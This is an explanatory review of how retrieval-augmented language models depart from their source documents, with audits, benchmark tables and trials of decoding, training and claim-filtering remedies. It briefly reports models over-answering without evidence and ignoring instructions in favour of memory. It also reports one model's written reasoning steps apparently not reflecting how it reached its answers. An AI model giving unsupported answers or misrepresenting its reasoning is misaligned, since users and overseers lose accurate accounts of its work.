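| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 42%, means 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude). The rates of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% at every depth.

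Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, meaning that a model given more pages mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the difficulty of the claims may also matter. An agent allowed only two tool calls can write only a short report on whatever its first results covered, with claims that are easy to support. An agent allowed 150 can attempt harder claims that combine several pages, which a judge that reads one page at a time will tend to reject.

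The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't state how many citations it checked at each depth. GPT-5.4's 78.6% would fit 11 out of 14, and Claude's figures at 50 calls would fit a sample of 49. If GPT-5.4's starting figure was 11 out of 14, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to well over 90%. The steady decline in Claude's figures is better evidence of a drop than GPT-5.4's first or last figure.

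### Legal and news assistants

Commercial products combine a search system, a model and an interface, and auditors usually have to test all three together. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study of legal research tools, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters this way. It found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%, counting bad citations as well as false statements. The companies have since changed their tools, so the rates apply only to the versions tested, but they show that searching a professionally edited legal database was not enough to make answers reliable.

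In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, rather than automated judges, graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

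One of the errors was ChatGPT naming Francis as the current pope months after his death. This may have been memory override, with years of training text about Francis outweighing recent news. The assistant could also have given the same answer because it didn't search at all or because its search returned an old article.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, with each major model. The cards often include factuality results, but these mostly come from testing the model's knowledge of the world without giving it a document to follow.

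OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, from OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), come from prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors. According to AIGazine, a news site, the results were:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
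| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

AIGazine reported this as a drop of 30 to 40%. Compared with GPT-5.1, the rate fell by 47% for claims and 34% for responses. Compared with GPT-5, it fell by 27% and 21%, because GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5. The choice between counting claims and counting responses matters even more to a reader, since the same model's rate is under 1% of claims but about one in seventeen responses.

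Benchmark scores are hard to compare over time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its safety results generally can't be compared with scores in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected its results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the test. Fortune (2026) quoted a disclaimer on the launch post that scores "are the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting for how long the model thinks. A customer who uses one setting for everything may get worse results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

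SimpleQA Verified is a set of short factual questions that models answer from memory. Google DeepMind reports a score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 70.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, scored only 6.5%, but it had the second-best citations of the 14 models that Onweller and colleagues tested. A SimpleQA score is therefore little help in choosing a model to answer questions from a company's handbook.

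Anthropic's card does at least cover "input hallucinations" separately from factual ones, and it reports tests of whether a model goes along with a false premise in a question. Those sections are closer to the problem of a model departing from what its user supplied.

### Memory, misreading or the wrong document

These tests count unsupported claims but don't show where the claims came from. If a research agent reports a company's revenue as $4.1 billion and the page it cites gives $3.8 billion, the model may have remembered the larger figure, misread a table, or taken the number from one of the dozens of other pages it had open. Each of these errors needs a different fix. The researchers who relabelled RAGTruth attributed few of the new errors they found to prior knowledge, but they had only the text to judge from.

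A small test by the AI company Seekr isolates the third fault. Seekr asked two open models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which look nearly identical from year to year (Sugue, 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*).

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
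| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

In the second row the right document was in the prompt every time, so the extra errors arose after retrieval. Llama got eight more questions wrong and Qwen four more, and four out of 80 could easily be chance. Seekr traced which document had shaped each answer and concluded that the models sometimes relied on a statement from the wrong year. The third row counts only questions that the models answered, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two, but the fall is far too large for that to matter. Most of the fall came from the search picking the wrong record.

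An auditor of the refund assistant would see the same wrong "30 days" whether the model had remembered it or copied it from last year's handbook. To tell which happened, the auditor needs a log of every page the search returned and the model's answer when it is given no page, but outside auditors of commercial products seldom get either.

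## Trials of methods that make models use the evidence

In Seekr's test on Treasury statements, bad searches prevented far more correct answers than misuse of the right page did, so better retrieval is the obvious first remedy.

### Better retrieval

A developer can rerank the search results to put the best passages first, add more passages to the prompt, or have the system search again when the first results aren't good enough. These methods can help if the handbook's refund page is missing from the prompt, but they do little when the model already has the page and still answers "30 days".

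Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) point out in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that adding passages also brings in irrelevant text, which makes answers worse. To address this, they split up the retrieved text and adapt the prompt.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate failed searches from failed reading by checking whether the retrieved text could have answered the question. They call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It need not be true, so last year's handbook counts as sufficient even if its answer is out of date. Two pages that disagree, with one giving 45 days and the other 30, are not sufficient unless something in them shows which figure applies.

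A system can test whether a text has enough information to answer a question before it generates an answer, whereas an entailment checker needs an answer to check. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Searching the text for the known correct answer matched those labels on only 81%.

The same 115 cases show how models behave with and without enough evidence. The context was sufficient in 63 of them.

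| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

If perfect retrieval made every context sufficient, and the models handled the new contexts as well as those that were already sufficient, Claude's overall error rate would fall from 18% to 3%. GPT-4o's would fall only from 14% to 13%, although it would answer many questions that it now declines. The benefit of better retrieval therefore depends on the model. These 2024 models are old, and 115 cases is a small sample.

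Some errors made with sufficient context have causes other than memory override. Joren and colleagues found that in some cases the model had failed to combine several facts, and in others the source contradicted the benchmark's answer key. They couldn't identify a cause for many of the errors.

Adding documents also made models less likely to decline to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 18.6% with them. Some of that drop is expected, because retrieval is meant to help models answer, but the wrong answers given when the documents lacked enough information suggest that a page that looks relevant can encourage a guess.

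### Searching until there is enough

Two of the *Sufficient Context* team have since built the idea into a Google product. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that breaks up a complex question and keeps searching until the context is sufficient. In one example, a user asks for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". If the first search finds project documents that only name the server, the system has to search again for its specifications.

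*S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which a judge model lists what is still missing to guide the next search. Under its prompt, the judge must rule the context insufficient even if it could answer from its training. Without that rule, a judge that had learned about 30-day refund periods in training might end the search before the system found the handbook.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent-based retrieval, warns that when a model searches repeatedly, a claim it invents in one round can become input to the next, and later steps can build on it. A search that stops once it has enough text to answer the question would also stop at an outdated page, such as last year's handbook, which answers the refund question completely.

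### Instructions to use only the document

When a model ignores a passage it is given, the simplest remedy is to tell it to use nothing else. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested that instruction with PFaithBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with two versions of a passage, one that contains the answer and a nearly identical one that lacks the key information. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage, or to reply "I don't know" if the passage isn't enough.

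Because the question stays the same, a model can't do well just by recognising which kinds of question tend to be answerable. Zhang and colleagues call answering without sufficient evidence over-answering, and declining despite sufficient evidence over-abstention. These are averages over the benchmark's four parts:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |
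| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The paper reports that 35 of 39 models lean towards over-answering, though its table of averages shows 34. There are only 27 distinct models, because 12 Qwen models are counted twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Turning reasoning on increased over-answering in ten of those twelve, often by more than 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training that rewards only correct answers has taught these models to try to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about benchmarks.

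All the models sometimes gave the correct answer even when the passage no longer contained it, and in most model families the larger models did so more often. The models had presumably answered from memory despite the instruction.

One part of the benchmark tests each question with a true passage and, separately, with a false one that supports a different answer. Gemma 4 31B gave the passage's answer 85.5% of the time when the passage was true and 42.1% when it was false. With false passages, it declined to answer 13.3% of the questions and gave some other answer to about 45%. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 86.4% with true passages to 34.5% with false ones. The scores don't separate remembered answers from other mistakes, but the instruction clearly wasn't enough to make either model use the passage consistently. In Jeripity Venkata's test, a similar instruction made five models adopt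 a single false sentence every time, but that is weak evidence that such an instruction works with longer passages.

Developers can also ask the model to quote the relevant sentence before it answers. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that conflicts with memory hardly affected models when they only had to copy a sentence from the passage. After copying "Customers have 45 days", a model has the right figure just before its answer, but it could still disregard the figure.

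Another option is to attribute the text to a speaker. The prompt might read "The shop's manager says that customers have 45 days. According to the manager, how long do they have?" This changes the question from what is true to what someone said, so what the model learned about other shops is no longer relevant. It also gives the model no reason to check whether the manager is wrong.

### Context-aware decoding

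Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, leave the prompt alone and change how the program picks each token. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and combines the two scores for every possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the refund assistant produces these scores:

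| | "30 days" | "45 days" |
|---|---|---|
| With the handbook page | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Without it | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Adjusted, a = 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The page lowered the score of "30 days" by 1 and raised that of "45 days" by 2.5, which wasn't quite enough to change the answer. Decoding with a = 1 applies the same shift again. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "45 days" rises from 38% to 95%. Any a above about 0.14 would change the answer.

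In Bayesian terms, setting a = 1 counts the page twice, as though a second, independent page contained the same evidence. Since there is only one page, the correction is justified only if the model was giving it too little weight. The correction also has no effect, whatever the value of a, if the page doesn't change the scores.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions using both the original documents and Longpre and colleagues' name-swapped versions. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched the document.

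| Model | Altered document, ordinary | Altered document, adjusted | Original document, ordinary | Original document, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| OPT 13B | 18.8 | 36.9 | 29.2 | 32.2 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA's score on altered documents nearly quadrupled, yet it still missed the document's answer more than 60% of the time. FLAN-T5, the only one of the three with instruction training, gained little on altered documents and lost three points on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's earlier training on the original questions. Current assistants have had far more instruction training, so they would probably gain less than LLaMA did. Like interventions on attention heads, the method also needs access that many commercial interfaces don't give, because it uses the score of every token.

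### Adjusting the correction

A fixed weight *a* applies the same strength of correction to every token, whether or not there is a conflict. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) reviews methods that vary the weight. AdaCAD recalculates it at each token from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document. COIECD first uses the change in entropy to test whether the token is in conflict. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflict for a whole sentence from the model's attention patterns and applies a stronger correction to more severe conflicts.

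The refund scores show that such a rule can be sensitive to the unit in which divergence is measured. If a is set equal to the divergence in natural logarithms, 0.12, "30 days" stays narrowly ahead, at 1.88 to 1.80. The same divergence is 0.17 in bits, which is enough for "45 days" to score higher, at 1.94 to 1.83. A divergence-based weight is also smallest when the document has had almost no effect, which is when memory overrides it most completely.

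None of these formulas contains a term for whether the document is right. If the shop's real period is 30 days and "45" is a misprint, the scores don't change, and a = 1 still gives "45" a probability of 95%. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* criticises existing methods for favouring the context in every case, and proposes a family of formulas that includes those methods as special cases.

### Training on altered documents

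Training can change how a model uses documents, so that its output doesn't have to be corrected at each token. The training data usually consists of documents that contradict the model's memory, with each document's answer marked as correct.

The largest such set here is *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026), with 99,094 altered passages. An AI research agent did the work under human supervision, from the idea to the draft paper. A program finds the answer in a passage, picks a name, date or number of the same type from a bank of 76,953, and replaces every mention of the answer with it. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori, so "Kiyomori" becomes the right answer.

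This is Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping on a larger scale, and it produces similarly clumsy text. One passage gives a man's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. An audit of 200 passages from only one of the two source datasets found no faults, but it checked things such as whether the new name had replaced the old one, not whether the text made sense. A showcase example from the other source dataset still names the Maldives where it should name Sri Lanka. Ju and colleagues report no training results, so the new dataset's effect on a model remains unknown.

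A model trained only on passages like these would learn to repeat whatever a document says, because its training data would include no documents that it should doubt and none that fail to answer the question.

### Training on pairs

Zhang and colleagues address the second gap by training on PFaithBench-style pairs with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. When the passage is insufficient, the model gets 1 point for declining to answer and loses 1 for answering. When the passage is sufficient, it gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for declining.

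They also tried mismatched training, in which all the sufficient passages came from one kind of question and all the insufficient ones from another. The two kinds were multi-hop questions, which require combining several passages, and single-hop questions, which need only one. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B both answered a question correctly from the sufficient passage and declined to answer it from the insufficient one.

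| Training | Multi-hop | Single-hop | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 19.1% |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 27.4% | 31.5% | 61.4% | 24.8% |
| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 0.0% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Both versions of each question | 61.0% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 42.4% |

In the third row, the model had learned to decline questions that looked multi-hop, and it declined 95.6% of them even when the passages contained the answer. Paired training removed that shortcut. The improvement carried over to the true and false passages in the last two columns, which come from a dataset that the training didn't use. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following stayed roughly the same.

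The mix of training passages also mattered, and an even split between sufficient and insufficient passages worked best. Both Llama models that Zhang and colleagues tested answered every question, including the unanswerable ones, when trained only on sufficient passages, and declined to answer when trained only on insufficient ones.

That may explain why an earlier trial failed. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. Most of the examples still had an answer as the target. After training, the share of multi-hop questions the model declined to answer fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

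Zhang and colleagues' reward has a flaw of its own. Let s be the model's estimate of the chance that a passage is sufficient, and c its chance of answering correctly if it is. Answering pays better than declining when

sc − (1 − s) > (1 − s) − s, or s > 2 / (3 + c)

A model certain to read the passage correctly should answer when s exceeds one half. Even a model with no chance of finding the right answer should answer when s exceeds two thirds, because a wrong answer on a sufficient passage is penalized less than declining.

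### Rewarding the true answer

*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for giving the true answer even when every document contradicts it. The model first answers each question without documents. If its answer is correct, some of the training examples for that question contain only false documents, and the model is rewarded only if it rejects them. If its answer is wrong, the examples always include a true document, either alone or among false ones.

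During training, the model tries five answers per question. The algorithm scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a question when all five answers fail. Ma and colleagues found that one type of conflict could then dominate training. ReCon monitors the strength of the learning signal from conflicts between documents and from conflicts with memory. When one signal becomes weaker than the other, ReCon returns to failed attempts of that type and has the model try new continuations from a point where its uncertainty jumped.

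These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores on ConflictBANK, a set of questions with true and false documents. The scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the true answer.

| Method | Documents disagree with each other | Documents disagree with memory | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK-PLUG (adjusts decoding only) | 63.2 | 47.7 | 56.1 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment (rewards the document's answer in conflicts with memory) | 77.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
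| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

ReCon scored almost ten points higher than the method that rewards following the documents on questions where the documents conflict with the model's memory. This fits the objection that a model trained to follow documents will also follow false ones. But the result supports the objection less than it seems to, because the score combines questions on which the model should follow the documents with questions on which it should resist them. A model trained to follow documents would do well on the first kind and badly on the second, and the combined score doesn't show these results separately.

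Rewarding truth could also bring back memory override. ReCon's training questions have public answers that a model may well have learned already, whereas the refund period in the handbook is private. A model that has learned to reject surprising documents when it has high confidence in its memory might reject the handbook. Ma and colleagues didn't test private documents, so a company would have to check this itself.

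### Breaking the conflict into parts

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use a prompt that makes the model work through the conflict before it answers. Context-driven decomposition has five steps, shown here for the refund question:

1. State the answer that the document supports ("45 days").
2. State the answer from memory ("30 days").
3. Compare the two.
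4. If they differ, find the premise that causes the conflict and judge whether it violates established facts.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

Chen and colleagues altered the documents for 2,250 questions by swapping names, shifting dates, adding contradictions or adding distracting evidence. The right answer was still the true one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt:

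| Prompt | Accuracy with altered documents |
|---|---|
| No document | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 63.7% |
| Instruction to override the document if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% |
| Context-driven decomposition | 78.1% |

A single instruction accounted for about 70% of the gain over ordinary RAG. Decomposition helped most when the error was in one identifiable claim. With swapped names, for example, it reached 88.0%, compared with 79.3% for the instruction. It made no clear difference with shifted dates or distracting evidence.

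With unaltered documents, decomposition lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. If a share f of the documents were false in the ways tested, it would beat ordinary RAG only when

78.1f + 67.2(1 − f) > 63.0f + 84.9(1 − f)

That requires f to exceed 0.54, and few shops have a handbook that is wrong more than half the time. Decomposition also uses about three times as much computing. A version that needed less computing used decomposition only when a separate prompt detected a likely contradiction, which happened for 30% of the questions. It scored 68.5% on altered documents, one point above the expected score for using decomposition on a random 30% of questions.

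Oddly, decomposition did better on altered documents than on true ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the altered documents often still contained evidence for the right answer, and that their scoring may have credited hedged replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash also generated the alterations, which may have affected its own results. On three Claude models, ordinary RAG already scored 76% to 79%, and decomposition added only 2 to 5 points.

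The written steps may not produce the answer, either. When Chen and colleagues inserted a statement that there was no conflict and the context should be trusted completely, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The Claude models' accuracy barely changed, so a reader can't assume that Claude's five steps explain its answer.

### When the document may be false

A model that follows its documents is most likely to err when the only document in the prompt is wrong. Chen and colleagues built 500 such prompts from common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Ordinary RAG answered 15.0% correctly, and decomposition answered 62.0%. Real searches seldom return only a single page chosen to mislead, so these figures describe an extreme case.

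The objection applies only when the employee wants the shop's actual policy, not just the handbook's wording. It is then natural to weigh the source's reliability, as Bayes' rule requires. ReCon's prompt includes an instruction to do this. It warns that the documents may be unreliable or even entirely wrong, and tells the model to use a reliable source if there is one and otherwise its own high-confidence knowledge. But a developer often knows more about reliability than the model can infer from the text. For example, the current handbook is more reliable than last year's edition, and both are more reliable than a web page about refunds in general. Software can apply that ranking before the model reads anything, by removing old editions from the search, though this won't catch a misprint in the current edition.

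An assistant can also show both answers and let the user decide: "The handbook gives 45 days. Many shops allow 30, so check with the manager if that looks wrong." The first two steps of decomposition already produce both answers. Showing both would help most with public facts, where the model's memory is useful. For a private policy, the answer from memory is a guess about other shops and might make an employee doubt a correct page. None of these trials measured whether people choose better when they see both answers.

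The two answers also need to come from separate runs. Chen and colleagues' prompt already includes the document when the model states its "memory", so the document may have influenced both answers.

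## Trials of removing unsupported claims and stating uncertainty

Even a model trained to use its documents will produce some answers that fail a check, and the system must then handle the rejected claims. In the refund assistant's earlier three-claim answer, the handbook supported the claim about the location of the returns desk but not those about the 30 days and the delivery charge.

The system could delete the two rejected claims, replace "30 days" with the handbook's sentence, have a model rewrite the answer, search again for a page on delivery charges, or withhold the answer. Deletion is the simplest, but it would leave only "The returns desk is on the second floor", which the handbook fully supports but which doesn't answer the employee's question. A second search might settle the question of delivery charges, but it wouldn't help with the refund period, because the right page is already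 in the prompt.

### What deletion costs

Suppose an answer has ten claims, two of them unsupported, and a checker flags 90% of the unsupported claims but also 10% of the supported ones. Deleting every flagged claim removes, on average, 1.8 unsupported claims and 0.8 supported ones, leaving 0.2 unsupported and 7.2 supported. The unsupported share falls from 20% to 0.2/7.4, or about 2.7%.

As a model makes fewer unsupported claims, the same checker deletes more supported claims for each unsupported one it removes. If only one claim in fifty were unsupported, that ratio would be more than five to one.

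### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of repairing the same answers. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to detect unsupported text and ran it on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. It flagged 916, of which 740 contained unsupported text and 176 were clean, according to the human labels. It missed another 203 flawed answers, which never reached the repair stage. This detector was the best of five training runs, one of which had failed, so a typical run would probably have made a worse selection.

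A program split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, then checked each claim against the whole source and gave it a support score:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

The trial compared four versions of each answer, which differed in how they treated the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5. The first version deleted these claims. In the second, the program tried to replace each claim with the source fragment that shared the most words with it. In the third, a smaller Qwen model tried to rewrite the claim. The fourth, a control, left the answer unchanged. The program rejected any replacement or rewrite that introduced a name, number or date absent from the source, or that failed a second check. If a rewrite failed, the program tried a replacement, and if a replacement failed, it deleted the claim. As a result, even the rewriting version deleted 1,642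 of the 3,014 claims.

One answer claimed "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source confirmed only the 15 years, not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while the rewrite kept "She could face 15 years in prison". Replacement sometimes failed badly. In a restaurant description, it replaced an unsupported claim about the ambiance with a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", which the study's measure of retained text counted as a success.

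Three language-model judges looked for unsupported text in each version:

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Flawed, according to Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Flawed, according to Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Flawed, according to Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods the same way, with deletion removing the most unsupported text and rewriting the least. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Qwen's judgments showed the largest improvement, but Qwen had also chosen which claims to repair, so its errors as a judge would tend to match its errors as a checker. Gemma labelled nearly everything flawed, including 98% of the original answers that people had labelled clean.

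The human labels give a more direct view of the deletions. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to them, and their counts imply these results for different cut-offs:

| Delete claims scoring below | Unsupported share of what remains | Supported claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 17.4% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 5.2% | 19.2% |
| 0.50 (used in the trial) | 3.9% | 27.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0% | 38.8% |

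Most of the benefit came from deleting the claims with the lowest scores. Raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.90 doubled the loss of good claims but reduced unsupported material by only two more points. At 0.50, deletion left 171 unsupported claims among those matched, which could affect at most 19% of the answers. The Qwen judge still flagged 54% of the answers, so many of the remaining flags were either false alarms or errors that the annotators had missed.

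The repairs changed 83.5% of the answers labelled clean, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it changed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues relabelled the same test set and found unsupported text in more than a third of the answers that had passed as clean. The repairs therefore probably damaged some sound answers and correctly changed others that had been mislabelled.

### Choosing the cut-off with a guarantee

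The cut-off of 0.5 was a convention. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, chooses the cut-off from data so that a stated share of answers will contain no unsupported claims. It works in five steps:

1. Collect some of the model's answers, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as supported or not.
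2. Score every claim with an automatic scorer.
3. For each answer, note the highest score that an unsupported claim received. Keeping only claims above that score would remove every error from the answer.
4. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of answers, α is the tolerated failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above this value.

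Suppose there are nine labelled answers and α is 0.2. Two answers have no unsupported claims, and the highest-scoring unsupported claims in the other seven score 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.88. The two clean answers take the first two places, and the cut-off is the score in position ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, which is 0.63. If a new answer comes from the same mix of questions, its highest unsupported score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places around the nine existing ones. In eight of those places it is no higher than 0.63, so the cut-off removes every unsupported claim. This holds even if the scorer is bad, but the cut-off is then higher and removes more good claims.

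In the refund answer, only the claim about the desk scored above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.63 keeps only that claim, and the procedure counts the result as a success, as it would an empty answer.

The guarantee is an average over many questions and many possible sets of labelled answers. It doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is sound, and it can hold overall while failing on one kind of question. The labels define what counts as an error, so if they are based on the handbook, the guarantee covers only faithfulness to the handbook.

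In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, GPT-4 wrote biographies, answered search queries and solved mathematics problems, and claims that scored below a cut-off were removed. The best scoring method sampled five more answers to each question and counted how many repeated each claim. It raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half the claims. For search queries, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points. For mathematics, removing only a tenth gave a similar gain. Each test had just 50 questions, half of them used to set the cut-off, and the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits.

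### Mostly empty answers

Stricter targets can delete nearly everything. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on systems that search several times before answering. They followed it with *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), in which the model decides for itself when to stop searching. These are results from both papers for a 95% target:

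| Model | Questions | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Fully supported, of the answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA (needs several pages) | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
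| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini met a 95% target with an official success rate of 96.4%, almost entirely by giving empty answers. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with any content from 65% to 10%. Among the answers with content, the share that were fully supported rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%.

GPT-6 Luna did better, but filtering still sharply reduced the number of fully supported answers. Before filtering, about 65 of every 100 of its answers to Natural Questions were fully supported and 35 were not. Afterwards, about 15 were fully supported, 2 were not, and 83 were empty.

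Part of the loss comes from the small samples. With 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, the position in step 4 is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the worst claim in the sample sets the cut-off. The scorer is probably a bigger problem. It multiplies a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, but a similar passage doesn't necessarily entail the claim. "Customers have 30 days" closely resembles "Customers have 45 days" and would probably score well. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, in a related method, raising the threshold can't correct for an unreliable scorer.

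In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment model matched or beat language models that rated their confidence in each claim. They estimated that it needed about a thirtieth of the computing used by one run of gpt-oss-20b. With every scorer they tried, filtering still removed many true claims at strict factuality targets.

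### When the questions change

The guarantee holds only if the new answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places, which stops being true if new answers differ systematically from the labelled ones. A cut-off set on refund questions gives no guarantee for warranty questions, or for refund questions after the supplier has replaced the model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully factual answers could then fall below the target, most severely on mathematics. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and the success rate dropped sharply.

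Also adding false claims to the labelled data could restore the success rate, if enough were added. But this raised the cut-off and left many more answers empty. A developer would also have to guess the future error rate. It is more practical to maintain the guarantee by labelling new answers whenever the questions, documents or model change.

### Agreement between samples

Mohri and Hashimoto counted how often a claim recurs. This method needs no document because it relies on the fact that invented answers tend to vary between attempts. Self-consistency methods sample several answers and either take the most common one or treat disagreement as a warning.

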